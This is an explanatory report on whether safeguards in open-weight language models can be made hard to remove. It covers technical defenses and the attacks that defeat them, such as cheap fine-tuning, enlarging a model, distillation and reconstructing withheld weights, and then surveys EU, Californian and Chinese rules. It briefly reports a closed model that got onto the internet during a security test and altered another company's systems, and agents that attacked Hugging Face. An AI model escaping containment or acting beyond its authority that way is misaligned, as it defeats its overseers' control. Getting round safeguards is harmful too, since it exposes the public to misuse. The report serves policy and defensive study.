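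The argument assumes that the attacker can change every weight, as anyone can with an open-weight model, and can get the training data. Much of a language model's training text is public, but training on some dangerous subjects may require private records. If no outsider could obtain those records at any price, T would be infinite and the inequality would set no limit.

The attacker must also know how to train a model. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training code and data private, so an outsider might have to spend far more than the developer did. But an attacker who wants help with one kind of weapon doesn't need a model that matches the original at everything, so a cheaper one may be enough.

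Casper and colleagues make the stronger claim that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. The inequality doesn't prove that fine-tuning will work, because it allows the attacker to discard the published weights. Their claim rests on the record of failed defenses.

The inequality sets a maximum cost of removal but no minimum. Take a model with 8 billion weights and suppose that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that took:

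6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations

At the speed and price assumed earlier, the computing would cost about $2 million, whereas 500 steps of fine-tuning on the same model cost about $1. A defense could therefore make removal a million times more expensive without contradicting the argument, though this doesn't show that anyone can build one.

### What researchers have proved

One formal result concerns defenses that work by slowing down fine-tuning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, include some of the developers of RepNoise. They start from a standard result about the fastest training methods of the usual kind, under simplified conditions:

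k ≥ √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

Here k is the number of training steps, d is the distance from the published weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is the remaining error the attacker will accept. L measures how sharply the model's error can curve as the weights change. When L is high, the attacker has to take smaller steps.

A defender could try to increase the distance d, increase L, or trap the attacker's training in a dead end. Rosati and colleagues reject every option except increasing L. They reject dead ends because they are rare and easy to escape, and increasing d because a trained model is already close to the weights it needs for most new tasks.

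One defense raises L while barely changing the model's answers. When the defense was strong enough, training with the usual methods broke the model at every setting tested. However, it also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

They then proved that an attacker who understands this kind of defense can undo it by enlarging the model. Let M be the largest factor by which any layer can amplify its input. The defender has made M very high, but an attacker who makes the model k times as deep (k no longer counts steps) can reduce it to M^(1/k). If M is 1,000,000, doubling the depth reduces it to 1,000 and tripling the depth reduces it to 100. The resources the attacker needs grow in proportion to the size of the model, while the defender's advantage shrinks much faster.

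In one test, the defense enlarged a model from 360 million weights to 876 million, and the attacker had to make the defended model about 4 times as large to undo the defense. When the researchers made the defense 100 times stronger, the attacker had to make the defended model about 10 times as large. Each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, a delay that would hardly stop an attacker.

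The proof assumes that the model's inputs have a limited size and that its other components don't amplify signals without limit, which the researchers consider realistic. It excludes attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to distill one by training a new model to imitate the original's answers. It also covers only defenses that slow training by raising L, and the case against the other two routes relies on earlier research. Data filtering might be an exception, since a model that never learned a subject may start much further from the weights an attacker wants.

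Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, study a different problem, how to give people a model that works properly only with its owner's permission. They prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers, because the attacker can use the answers to build a copy. The number of answers needed for a good copy is roughly proportional to:

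(c + log(1/δ)) / ε²

In this formula, c measures the complexity of the model, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and ε is now the acceptable error in the copy. Halving ε quadruples the number of answers needed. The result assumes that the attacker's type of model can reproduce the original and that the questions are a random sample. It leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified, so an owner can't use it to calculate a safe limit for a real model.

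Their other main theorem shows that a permission check can be inseparable from the model if indistinguishability obfuscation works for models of that type. This technique scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. But *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) describes obfuscation with such guarantees as impractical even for small machine-learning models.

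Each of these proofs rules out a whole class of defenses, provided that its assumptions hold. The failures of TAR and other defenses show only that the tested defenses are weak, and someone could still invent a better one. Rosati and colleagues attacked ten earlier defenses and found that all of them failed when the attacker varied the speed of training. Even a filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues' experiment scored above 60% on the original biology test after about 126 steps at the fastest setting, although TAR lasted only about half as long.

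### Split deployment

An attacker can still train a new model no matter what a developer withholds. But published weights save the attacker millions of dollars, and a developer can remove much of that saving by withholding part of the model.

In split deployment, the user's computer holds part of the model and the developer's server holds the rest. SLIP, a method developed mainly at Microsoft, aims to leave most of the computing to the user while the server keeps a small part that contains most of the model's value. Every answer requires both parts. The server disguises its results with random noise so that the user can't work out the hidden weights from them, and the protocol later removes the noise.

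Refael and colleagues assume that the attacker has complete control of the user's computer. They call a split safe if the exposed part helps an attacker copy the model no more than asking it questions would. To measure how much the exposed part helps, they divide the original model's error by the error of the attacker's reconstruction. If the original has an error of 2 and the reconstruction has an error of 8, the result is 0.25. A result near 1 would mean the attacker had recovered almost everything.

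*SLIP-SEC* (2025), a companion paper, formally proves that the exchange between the two computers is secure, even if the user cheats. But Refael and colleagues only hypothesize that every large language model can be split safely. An attacker might train a replacement for the missing part, and the researchers report that fine-tuning the exposed part restored some of its performance.

Early experiments on small image models suggested that hiding very little could be enough to protect a model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *NNSplitter*, altered 275 of a model's 11 million weights and kept the original values in secure hardware. The exposed model's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing on that test. *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022), however, found that an attacker's advantage became insignificant only once the owner had encrypted more than 20% of the weights.

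Casper and colleagues are less optimistic. They write that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and that nobody understands well how the difficulty of reconstruction changes with the size of the model or the share hidden. Until someone measures this on a large model, a developer can't know how much to withhold.

The main practical drawback is delay, because a language model generates one token at a time and the two computers must exchange data for each one. The user also needs a connection, and the developer has to keep the server running.

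These designs also reduce users' privacy. In SLIP, the server receives the user's input. Some other designs send it only the model's internal signals, but Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, accurately reconstructed users' inputs from such signals, even after adding noise to them. Access to users' inputs does help a developer who wants to watch for misuse.

### Hardware locking

A hardware lock restricts a model to approved devices. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes hard locks, which scramble the weights using a fingerprint of the device. An approved device can reproduce the fingerprint and unscramble the weights as it runs the model, but the model is useless on any other device.

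One version of the fingerprint measures how long a chip takes to do a fixed series of additions, but it has at most about a million possible values, and some chips share the same value. A better version uses tiny manufacturing differences in a memory chip. Clifford and colleagues consider a lock based on this better version infeasible to reverse without the approved device, and they expect it to add little computation.

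They also describe soft locks, which make a model slower or less accurate on other hardware. Reversing one costs about as much as fine-tuning the model, so soft locks would mostly deter casual users.

However, the locks aren't designed to stop someone with physical access to an approved device, which every legitimate customer has. Clifford and colleagues state that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around any of the locks. If one customer extracts the unscrambled weights and posts them, everyone else can use them without the lock.

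A stronger version runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the computer's owner can't inspect. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside, and the processor can prove to the developer which program it is running. The developer could then let people query the model but not fine-tune it. Cheng and colleagues wrote that this approach couldn't be used for large models because suitable graphics chips weren't commercially available. Clifford and colleagues, however, list Nvidia's H100 and H200 as supporting it.

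The developer must then trust the chip's manufacturer, and users must buy particular hardware. Casper and colleagues expect that requirement to shut out some poorer developers, and think that locking could be useful for safety only in niche applications.

### Encrypted computation

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the design Cheng and colleagues describe, the developer publishes encrypted weights and keeps the key. The user's computer runs the model and produces an encrypted answer, which the developer decrypts only if the request is permitted.

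If a model's weights are encrypted, the user can copy the files but can't read the weights. *Structured access* (2022) points out that encrypted weights resist fine-tuning. The user could still collect decrypted answers and train another model on them to imitate the original, so the developer would have to limit how many answers it decrypts.

Speed is the main obstacle. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the encryption often makes a model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, and Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that existing systems were practical only for models with tens of millions of weights.

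Researchers have since run much larger models on encrypted questions. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports processing a 128-token input in 366 seconds on one H100 chip. Running a model normally takes about two operations per weight per token, so at the speed assumed earlier the same work would take about 0.007 seconds without encryption, which makes the encrypted run roughly 50,000 times slower. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a similar task to 21.6 seconds using eight graphics cards.

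These systems hide the user's question from the server, which can read all the weights. They are not evidence that an 8-billion-weight model can run with encrypted weights. Encrypting the weights as well would probably be slower still, because many calculations that now combine an encrypted number with an ordinary one would have to combine two encrypted numbers. The best available estimate of the practical limit for encrypted weights is still tens of millions of weights.

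### Fine-tuning on the provider's computers

A provider can let customers adapt a model without giving them any of its weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version, and the customer uses it through the provider's service. The provider can check the examples before training, test the new version afterward, and monitor its use.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the underlying problem, because fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards of hosted models. That is true, but a provider can still switch off a hosted model if it finds that the safeguards have been removed.

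Fine-tuning attacks are hard to detect because attackers can disguise harmful examples. Tests of the finished model can cover only a small share of the questions a customer might ask. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that examines the customer's data and the resulting model. The agent caught 50% of attacks at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs.

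Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs and 20 are malicious. The agent would catch 10 of the malicious jobs, miss the other 10, and flag about 100 harmless ones. Someone would have to review about 110 flagged jobs to find the 10 malicious ones. A provider could catch more by accepting more false alarms, but legitimate customers would face more delays.

Providers can also add protections during training and when the model answers. *MetaDefense* (2025) reports that this approach substantially reduced successful attacks on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, while preserving its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

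### Which designs are still open-weight releases

The table shows whether users can download, run and alter a model under each design, as they can with an open-weight model.

| Design | Download | Run without the developer | Alter | Open-weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance training or data filtering | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps at some cost | Yes |
| Soft hardware lock | Yes | Yes, but worse on other hardware | Yes | Yes |
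| Hard hardware lock | Yes, scrambled | Only on approved devices | Only after unlocking | No |
| Split deployment | Only part | No | Only the exposed part | No |
| Encrypted weights | Yes, unreadable | No | Not in any useful way | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning | No | No | Only through the provider | No |

Casper and colleagues likewise exclude split deployment, hardware locking and encrypted models from open-weight release, because users can't run the full model independently. They see these designs as possible stages before a full release, when a developer can still watch how people use the model and change its safeguards. They suggest that a developer offering hosted fine-tuning as such a stage would usually leave customers' data unrestricted, because it would want to see how people misuse the model. Once the developer publishes the full weights, these designs no longer protect the model.

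## What laws and codes require about removal

None of the main AI rules in the European Union, the United States or China requires a model's safeguards to be impossible to remove. A California law on hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio comes closest, but it requires only what is technically feasible. Most rules impose lesser duties. Developers may have to foresee removal, make it harder, or forbid it by contract. Websites may have to stop offering some altered models, and people who alter a model may be held responsible for the result.

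The EU's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, has separate rules for general-purpose models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as Llama, can do many kinds of tasks. A system is a finished product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Act calls the company legally responsible for either its provider.

### Duties to foresee removal

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Their providers must plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines this as use outside the system's intended purpose that could result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are available on public sites, so a provider would have difficulty arguing that removal is unpredictable.

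But these duties don't begin until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for safety components of regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). They also don't cover a general chatbot with no high-risk use, even if its answers could be dangerous without safeguards.

The Act has further rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category. The European Commission enforces these rules and explains them in guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). A developer can't leave the category by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe.

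Developers in this category can comply by following a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories must leave a safety margin in case someone gets around or deactivates their safeguards. Their testers must be at least as good as likely misusers at drawing out the model's abilities, and must consider whether the safeguards will become less effective later.

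Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report comparing the model's risks when its safeguards are in place with its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out, which amounts to reporting the safety gap. The code mentions fine-tuning as one way to draw out those abilities, so a signatory that publishes weights would struggle to justify skipping a removal test.

After releasing a model, signatories to the code must give some outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one that meets the code's conditions. The code also suggests monitoring software repositories for patterns of use, which could reveal copies whose safeguards have been removed.

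These duties apply to few models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the duties would cover 5 to 15 providers. The 8-billion-weight model in the earlier cost calculation took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, one fourteenth of the threshold. Many of the models that people strip of safeguards are no larger than this one, so they probably fall outside the systemic-risk rules unless the Commission designates them individually.

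The US government has only voluntary guidance on the subject. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. It advises developers to predict how people might misuse a model and to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. It also advises them to consider that once they publish a model's weights, they have few ways to reverse the release or prevent changes to the model.

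### Duties to resist removal

Measure 5.1 of the EU code deals most directly with resistance to removal. Signatories must use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they will release the model. Jailbreaking means using a prompt to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. The measure doesn't specify how many hours, dollars or training steps of attack a safeguard must withstand, so each signatory has to justify its own standard to the AI Office.

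The reference to release makes the requirement depend on how a model is released. A hosted model's safeguards need to withstand only what customers can do through the provider's service. The same wording seems to require far more of an open-weight release, and independent testers have not yet found a defense for such releases that would stop a determined attacker.

The code allows alternatives to such a defense. The European Commission's text requires safeguards that keep the risk acceptable, and it counts delaying the publication of weights as one of them. A developer could also comply by showing that the model isn't too dangerous even with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss. A developer that can't show this and has no working defense must withhold the weights, because Measure 4.2 forbids signatories to release a model whose risks they have not found acceptable.

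The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorized outsiders to change how they behave by exploiting a weakness. A bank's loan assistant must therefore resist hackers, but the requirement does little to address a bank that fine-tunes its own copy, since the bank is not an unauthorized outsider.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, sets a standard for how well safeguards must resist removal, for one type of content. It bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers have until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to Mayer Brown.

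The ban covers any system designed to produce such images. It also covers a general system if such images are a predictable and repeatable result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under an explanatory passage in the European Union text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Providers must allow for foreseeable ways around the safeguards, but only those that need no significant technical modification.

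Suppose a company publishes an image generator with safeguards against such images. The company has probably broken the rule if users can defeat the safeguards with a reworded prompt, but probably hasn't if defeating them takes a specialist several weeks of retraining. The answer is less clear if an automated program can remove them in ten minutes, because the change is technical and alters the weights but takes the user hardly any skill or time. The amendments don't define "significant", so regulators and courts will have to decide whether the word refers to the effort involved or the effect on the model.

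When people report that someone has got around the safeguards, the provider must make reasonable corrections, taking into account whether the release was open source. For an open-weight model, that might mean publishing a safer version.

The ban also applies to a deployer who uses a system to make these images, including one who removed the safeguards first. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so criminal law would apply instead to someone who removes an image generator's safeguards for private use.

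### Marks on AI output

The AI Act also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* says the marking technique must be effective, reliable and robust as far as technically feasible. The Commission says the Act's transparency duties apply from August 2, 2026, while the law firm Mayer Brown gives December 2 as the start date for marking. The later date appears to be the end of a grace period for systems already on the market.

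Marks are safeguards that help people recognize AI output but, unlike refusals, don't stop the model from producing it. They are relevant here because lawmakers have written much more about removing marks than about removing refusals.

The AI Act exempts many free, open-source systems from its rules, but not from its marking requirement. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft of the marking code suggested building marks into the weights of open-weight models during training, to help companies that later use the models. Such a mark would be harder to remove than one added by a separate program, which anyone running the model could leave out.

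The final code calls for marks that withstand malicious removal as well as ordinary handling such as screenshots, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. The code is voluntary, but about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Organizations that don't sign must show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

### California's AI Transparency Act

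The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) covers removal in more detail than any other law discussed here. It took effect on August 2, 2026, after a 2025 amendment delayed it by seven months. It applies to companies that make a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users.

These companies must put a hidden label in every image, video or audio file that their systems create. As far as feasible and reasonable, the label must include the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The companies must also let users add a visible label and must offer a free public tool that detects the hidden one. Both labels must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible".

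Someone can remove a label from a finished picture or change the system so that it stops adding labels. The requirement that labels be hard to remove covers finished pictures, and the law relies on contracts to deal with changes to the system.

A company that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add hidden labels. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

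If a company discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a licensee has disabled labelling in its image generator, it must revoke the license by 9 a.m. on Friday. Each day late is a separate violation with a civil penalty of $5,000, so a company that revoked the license ten days late would owe about $50,000. The penalty is therefore small for a large developer unless the delay is long or there are many licensees.

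A licensee that keeps using the system faces a court order and the state's legal costs, but the law does not separately provide for a fine. The 2025 amendment made this less clear because it makes any "violator" of the law liable for the $5,000 penalty but keeps the passage on court orders for licensees.

The contract rule works well for hosted models, because the developer can close the licensee's account. If the licensee has the weights, revoking the license makes further use illegal but doesn't stop the model from working. The developer of an open-weight image generator may also be unable to revoke the license. Apache 2.0, a common open-source license, grants its copyright permissions irrevocably, so a developer who has to be able to revoke them would need different terms from the start.

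The law protects only labels, so it would not require a developer to revoke the license of someone who removed an image generator's refusals but left its labelling intact. The labelling duties also don't apply to text, so they don't cover most of the stripped language models researchers have counted.

### Duties on hosting sites

From January 1, 2027, California will also forbid hosting platforms from knowingly offering a generative AI system that doesn't add the required labels. The law defines a hosting platform as a website or app from which California residents can download a system's source code or weights, which would almost certainly include Hugging Face.

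The scope of this duty is unclear. The law requires labels only from developers whose systems have more than one million monthly users, so a hobbyist's image model doesn't have to add them. The California Legislature could have meant that platforms must remove every image generator that doesn't add labels, or only those whose developers were required to add them. The narrower reading would leave most altered models online, since few of their developers have that many users.

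The word "knowingly" narrows the duty further. A platform that never tests uploaded models won't usually know which of them add labels, although it could learn this from a complaint. The provision that counts each day as a separate violation doesn't mention hosting platforms, so a platform might owe $5,000 for an offense that would cost a developer far more.

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent rule. In an example from the guidelines that PPC Land reproduced, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider, and the repository's owner is not. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to deal with reports of illegal content, but a language model isn't illegal merely because it never refuses a request.

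### Duties passed on by contract in the EU

The EU's marking code also requires signatories to forbid users, by contract, to remove or tamper with marks, though Slaughter and May point out that this doesn't make the provider responsible for what others do. IPTC, an association that sets technical standards for news media, quotes a measure under which signatories themselves must not intentionally remove existing marks from content that their systems transform.

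EU law may discourage a similar clause for built-in safeguards. Developers of free, open-source models below the systemic-risk level don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, they must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines allow proportionate safety terms against dangerous uses, but describe the right to modify as free of restrictions.

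A developer should therefore be able to keep its exemption if its license bans using the model to build weapons, but it could lose the exemption if the license bans removing the model's refusals. Developers of systemic-risk models can't claim the exemption anyway, so they lose nothing by adding a ban on removing refusals.

Contracts can also shift responsibility for high-risk systems. When another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally give that company documentation, information about known failures, and technical access. The European Union amendments waive this duty if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may make this change.

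### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, someone who alters an AI system takes over the provider's duties if they make a substantial modification to a high-risk system and it remains high-risk, or if they give a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change made after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan for in its original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or alter the purpose the provider assessed it for. Suppose a recruitment firm removes the safeguards that keep an applicant-ranking program from considering a person's sex. The change probably affects compliance, so the firm would become the provider. If the same firm removed the safeguards from a chatbot it used to write advertisements, Article 25 wouldn't apply, because the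 chatbot isn't high-risk before or after the change.

If the original provider predicted that customers would remove a safeguard, someone might argue that the removal was "foreseen" and therefore isn't a substantial modification. The more sensible reading is that the exception for foreseen changes covers those the provider planned and assessed, such as scheduled updates.

Article 25 covers AI systems, and the Act doesn't specify when a person who alters a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, dated July 18, 2025 in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

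### Why cheap removal falls below the line

If a modifier fine-tunes all of a model's weights without adding any, the number of weights cancels out of the earlier rule of thumb for training:

modification computing ÷ original computing = tokens used in the modification ÷ tokens used in the original training

The 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would reach the threshold after training on about 5 trillion. The 500-step attack used 8 million tokens, so it would have to be about 625,000 times as long to reach the threshold.

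| Change to a model | Tokens used | Tokens needed to reach the line | How far below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on the 8-billion-weight model | 8 million | 5 trillion | 625,000 times |
| 5,000 steps on the same model | 80 million | 5 trillion | 62,500 times |
| Longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models | 305 million | 183 billion | 600 times |
| Direct edit of the weights | No training | Not applicable | No training to count |

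Even the attack meant to restore filtered biology falls far short, although it adds dangerous knowledge as well as changing the model's behavior.

The guidelines set a fallback threshold for modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The 500 steps take about 3.8 × 10^17 operations, about 87,000 times fewer. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 100 times higher.

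The threshold roughly measures how much additional training someone has given a model. It suits the copyright and documentation duties, which depend on how much new data the modifier used. It is a poor measure of safeguard removal, because removing refusals requires hardly any new data.

Because the compute threshold is only indicative, a regulator could still argue that stripping the safeguards from a dangerous model significantly changes its systemic risk. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines say that few modifications currently meet this threshold and that the Commission may change its approach.

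One of the Commission's reasons for the threshold is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. This implies that the original provider remains responsible for smaller changes. If the model has systemic risk, the provider has to consider in its own assessment whether such changes could remove the safeguards. For other models, the systemic-risk rules don't require anyone to assess the effects of removing safeguards.

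A modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold may still fall outside the Act's duties, which apply to people who supply a model in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. A hobbyist who posts models stripped of safeguards for fun may not be covered. Venice.ai, a company that paid for a stripped version of a Mistral model, is clearly acting commercially, but this kind of fine-tuning would normally stay far below the threshold. If the company offers a chat service in the EU, it would still have duties as the provider of that system, including those under the ban on intimate images.

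Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model, though for an open-weight model that would only end official downloads.

### Liability for injuries

Regulators enforce the AI Act, whereas the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by defective products claim compensation. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer is liable without proof of negligence if a defect in its product causes death, injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data files.

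Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. If a company removes a medical chatbot's safeguards and sells it, and the chatbot gives a patient lethal advice, the patient's family could sue the company. The company would escape liability if it proved that the fault lay in a part of the product it hadn't changed.

A claim against the original developer would be harder. The family would have to argue that the product was defective because its safeguards were too easy to remove. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its foreseeable uses. These include misuse only if it isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. A tired worker's carelessness may qualify, but deliberately removing a model's safeguards to plan a crime probably won't. The result could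 resemble New York's decision on the molding machine, although the EU courts haven't yet applied the new directive to a case like this.

The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects most hobbyists, including those who publish models with the safeguards removed. It is less clear whether the exclusion protects a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. If another company builds the free model into a commercial product, an injured person can sue that company.

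### The vetoed California bill

California's legislature took a broader approach to modified models in Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

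The duty extended to derivatives, which included exact copies, copies altered without fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer was therefore still responsible for copies whose safeguards had been removed at low cost. Someone who exceeded that threshold and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new model.

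The bill set its line at 30% of its threshold for covered models, close to the EU's one third. The important difference is that below this line, the bill explicitly required the original developer to take reasonable care over altered copies, while the EU reaches a similar result only by implication and only for systemic-risk models. Neither approach would have covered the 8-billion-weight model, which took less than a hundredth of the computing in the bill's threshold.

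The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to make safeguards irremovable. It also required them to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies they controlled. Developers of open-weight models still feared that no amount of care would be enough for copies that other people could alter.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it applied to models based on their cost and size, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law sets no standard for how well safeguards must resist removal.

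### The federal government and China

The Trump administration issued an executive order on AI in June 2026 and has since begun a voluntary safety review of new models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that little is known about the review and that it apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, the federal government will skip the models whose safeguards outsiders can easily remove. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association.

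China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude organizations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A company that runs a public chatbot on a downloaded model is responsible for what the chatbot produces, but the rules set no standard for how well the model's weights must resist changes.

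Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files' metadata. California tells developers to make labels hard to remove, while China also forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide them, or to supply tools or services for doing so. No equivalent ban covers programs that strip refusals from models.

### How close the rules come to non-removability

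The adopted text of the EU ban on intimate images requires reasonable and adequate measures that reliably prevent the images. When negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that companies would have to build "permanent safety blocks" into their core software, but the adopted text has no such requirement.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Standard of resistance | What it protects |
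|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 5.1 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | "Sufficiently robust" | Refusals, filters and other safeguards |
| EU ban on intimate images | Providers must comply by December 2, 2026 | Reasonable and adequate, short of significant technical modification | Safeguards against two kinds of content |
| EU marking duty | In force, with a later date for some systems | Robust as far as technically feasible | Marks on output |
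| California AI Transparency Act | In force; hosting duty from January 2027 | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where feasible | Labels on images, video and audio |
| China's labelling rules | In force | None for the design; people may not maliciously remove labels | Labels on output |
| California Senate Bill 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable care, including for altered copies | Safeguards against critical harms |

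California's law is the only one in the table that uses the word "permanent", and it accepts "extraordinarily difficult to remove" as an alternative. The requirement applies only as far as is technically feasible, which weakens it further for open-weight models. A company can label a hosted generator's images on its own servers, but it can't do this with a downloaded model, so much less is feasible. The law therefore requires the least for the models that are easiest to alter, unless a court decides that a developer who could have kept the model hosted had a feasible way to protect the label.

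## Arguments for and against requiring resistance to removal

Some people want the law to require much more resistance to removal than it does now, while others think any such requirement would end the release of open-weight models without making anyone safer.

### The case for a requirement

The case for making developers build safeguards that resist removal has four premises:

1. People will foreseeably remove the safeguards of an open-weight model.
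2. Some of them could cause grave harm with the result.
3. The developer can reduce that harm more cheaply than anyone else can.
4. Nobody can undo the release.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, defends much of this case. He argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason for publication to excuse it from the same testing. But he asks for risk reduction in general and doesn't propose a level of resistance to removal.

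Almost nobody disputes that removal is foreseeable. Opponents use this to argue that requiring safeguards is useless if people can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that closed models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation, which copies a model by training another on its answers. The comparison is imperfect because the provider of a hosted model can close a user's account. A better reply is that removable safeguards still stop people who would never look for a copy without them.

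People disagree more about how serious the harm would be. MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who told a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked it how to make a virus. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was correct, so the example shows only that the model didn't refuse. A programmer who blogs as antirez considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks and expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents fits that prediction. But a large risk of laboratory accidents doesn't make the risk from misuse of published models small.

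The third premise holds for some measures, such as data filtering, which is cheap and which only the developer can do, but not for resistance training, which makes the model worse for ordinary users and barely slows an attacker. For biological weapons, other businesses may be better placed to help. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) suggests that companies that make custom DNA should screen orders more rigorously. That would also hinder people who used a closed model or no model at all.

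How much evidence lawmakers should wait for depends partly on whether a release can be reversed. In their earlier report, Özcan and colleagues conceded that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argued that waiting for clear proof of harm could be a serious mistake. Waiting would be reasonable if developers could recall a model, but they can't, so proof that a model is dangerous would come too late for that model and would help only with later ones.

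Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if resistant safeguards would reduce the harm. A developer could also reduce it by hosting a dangerous model instead of releasing its weights. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to reduce the harm.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the dispute a US policy issue in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation.

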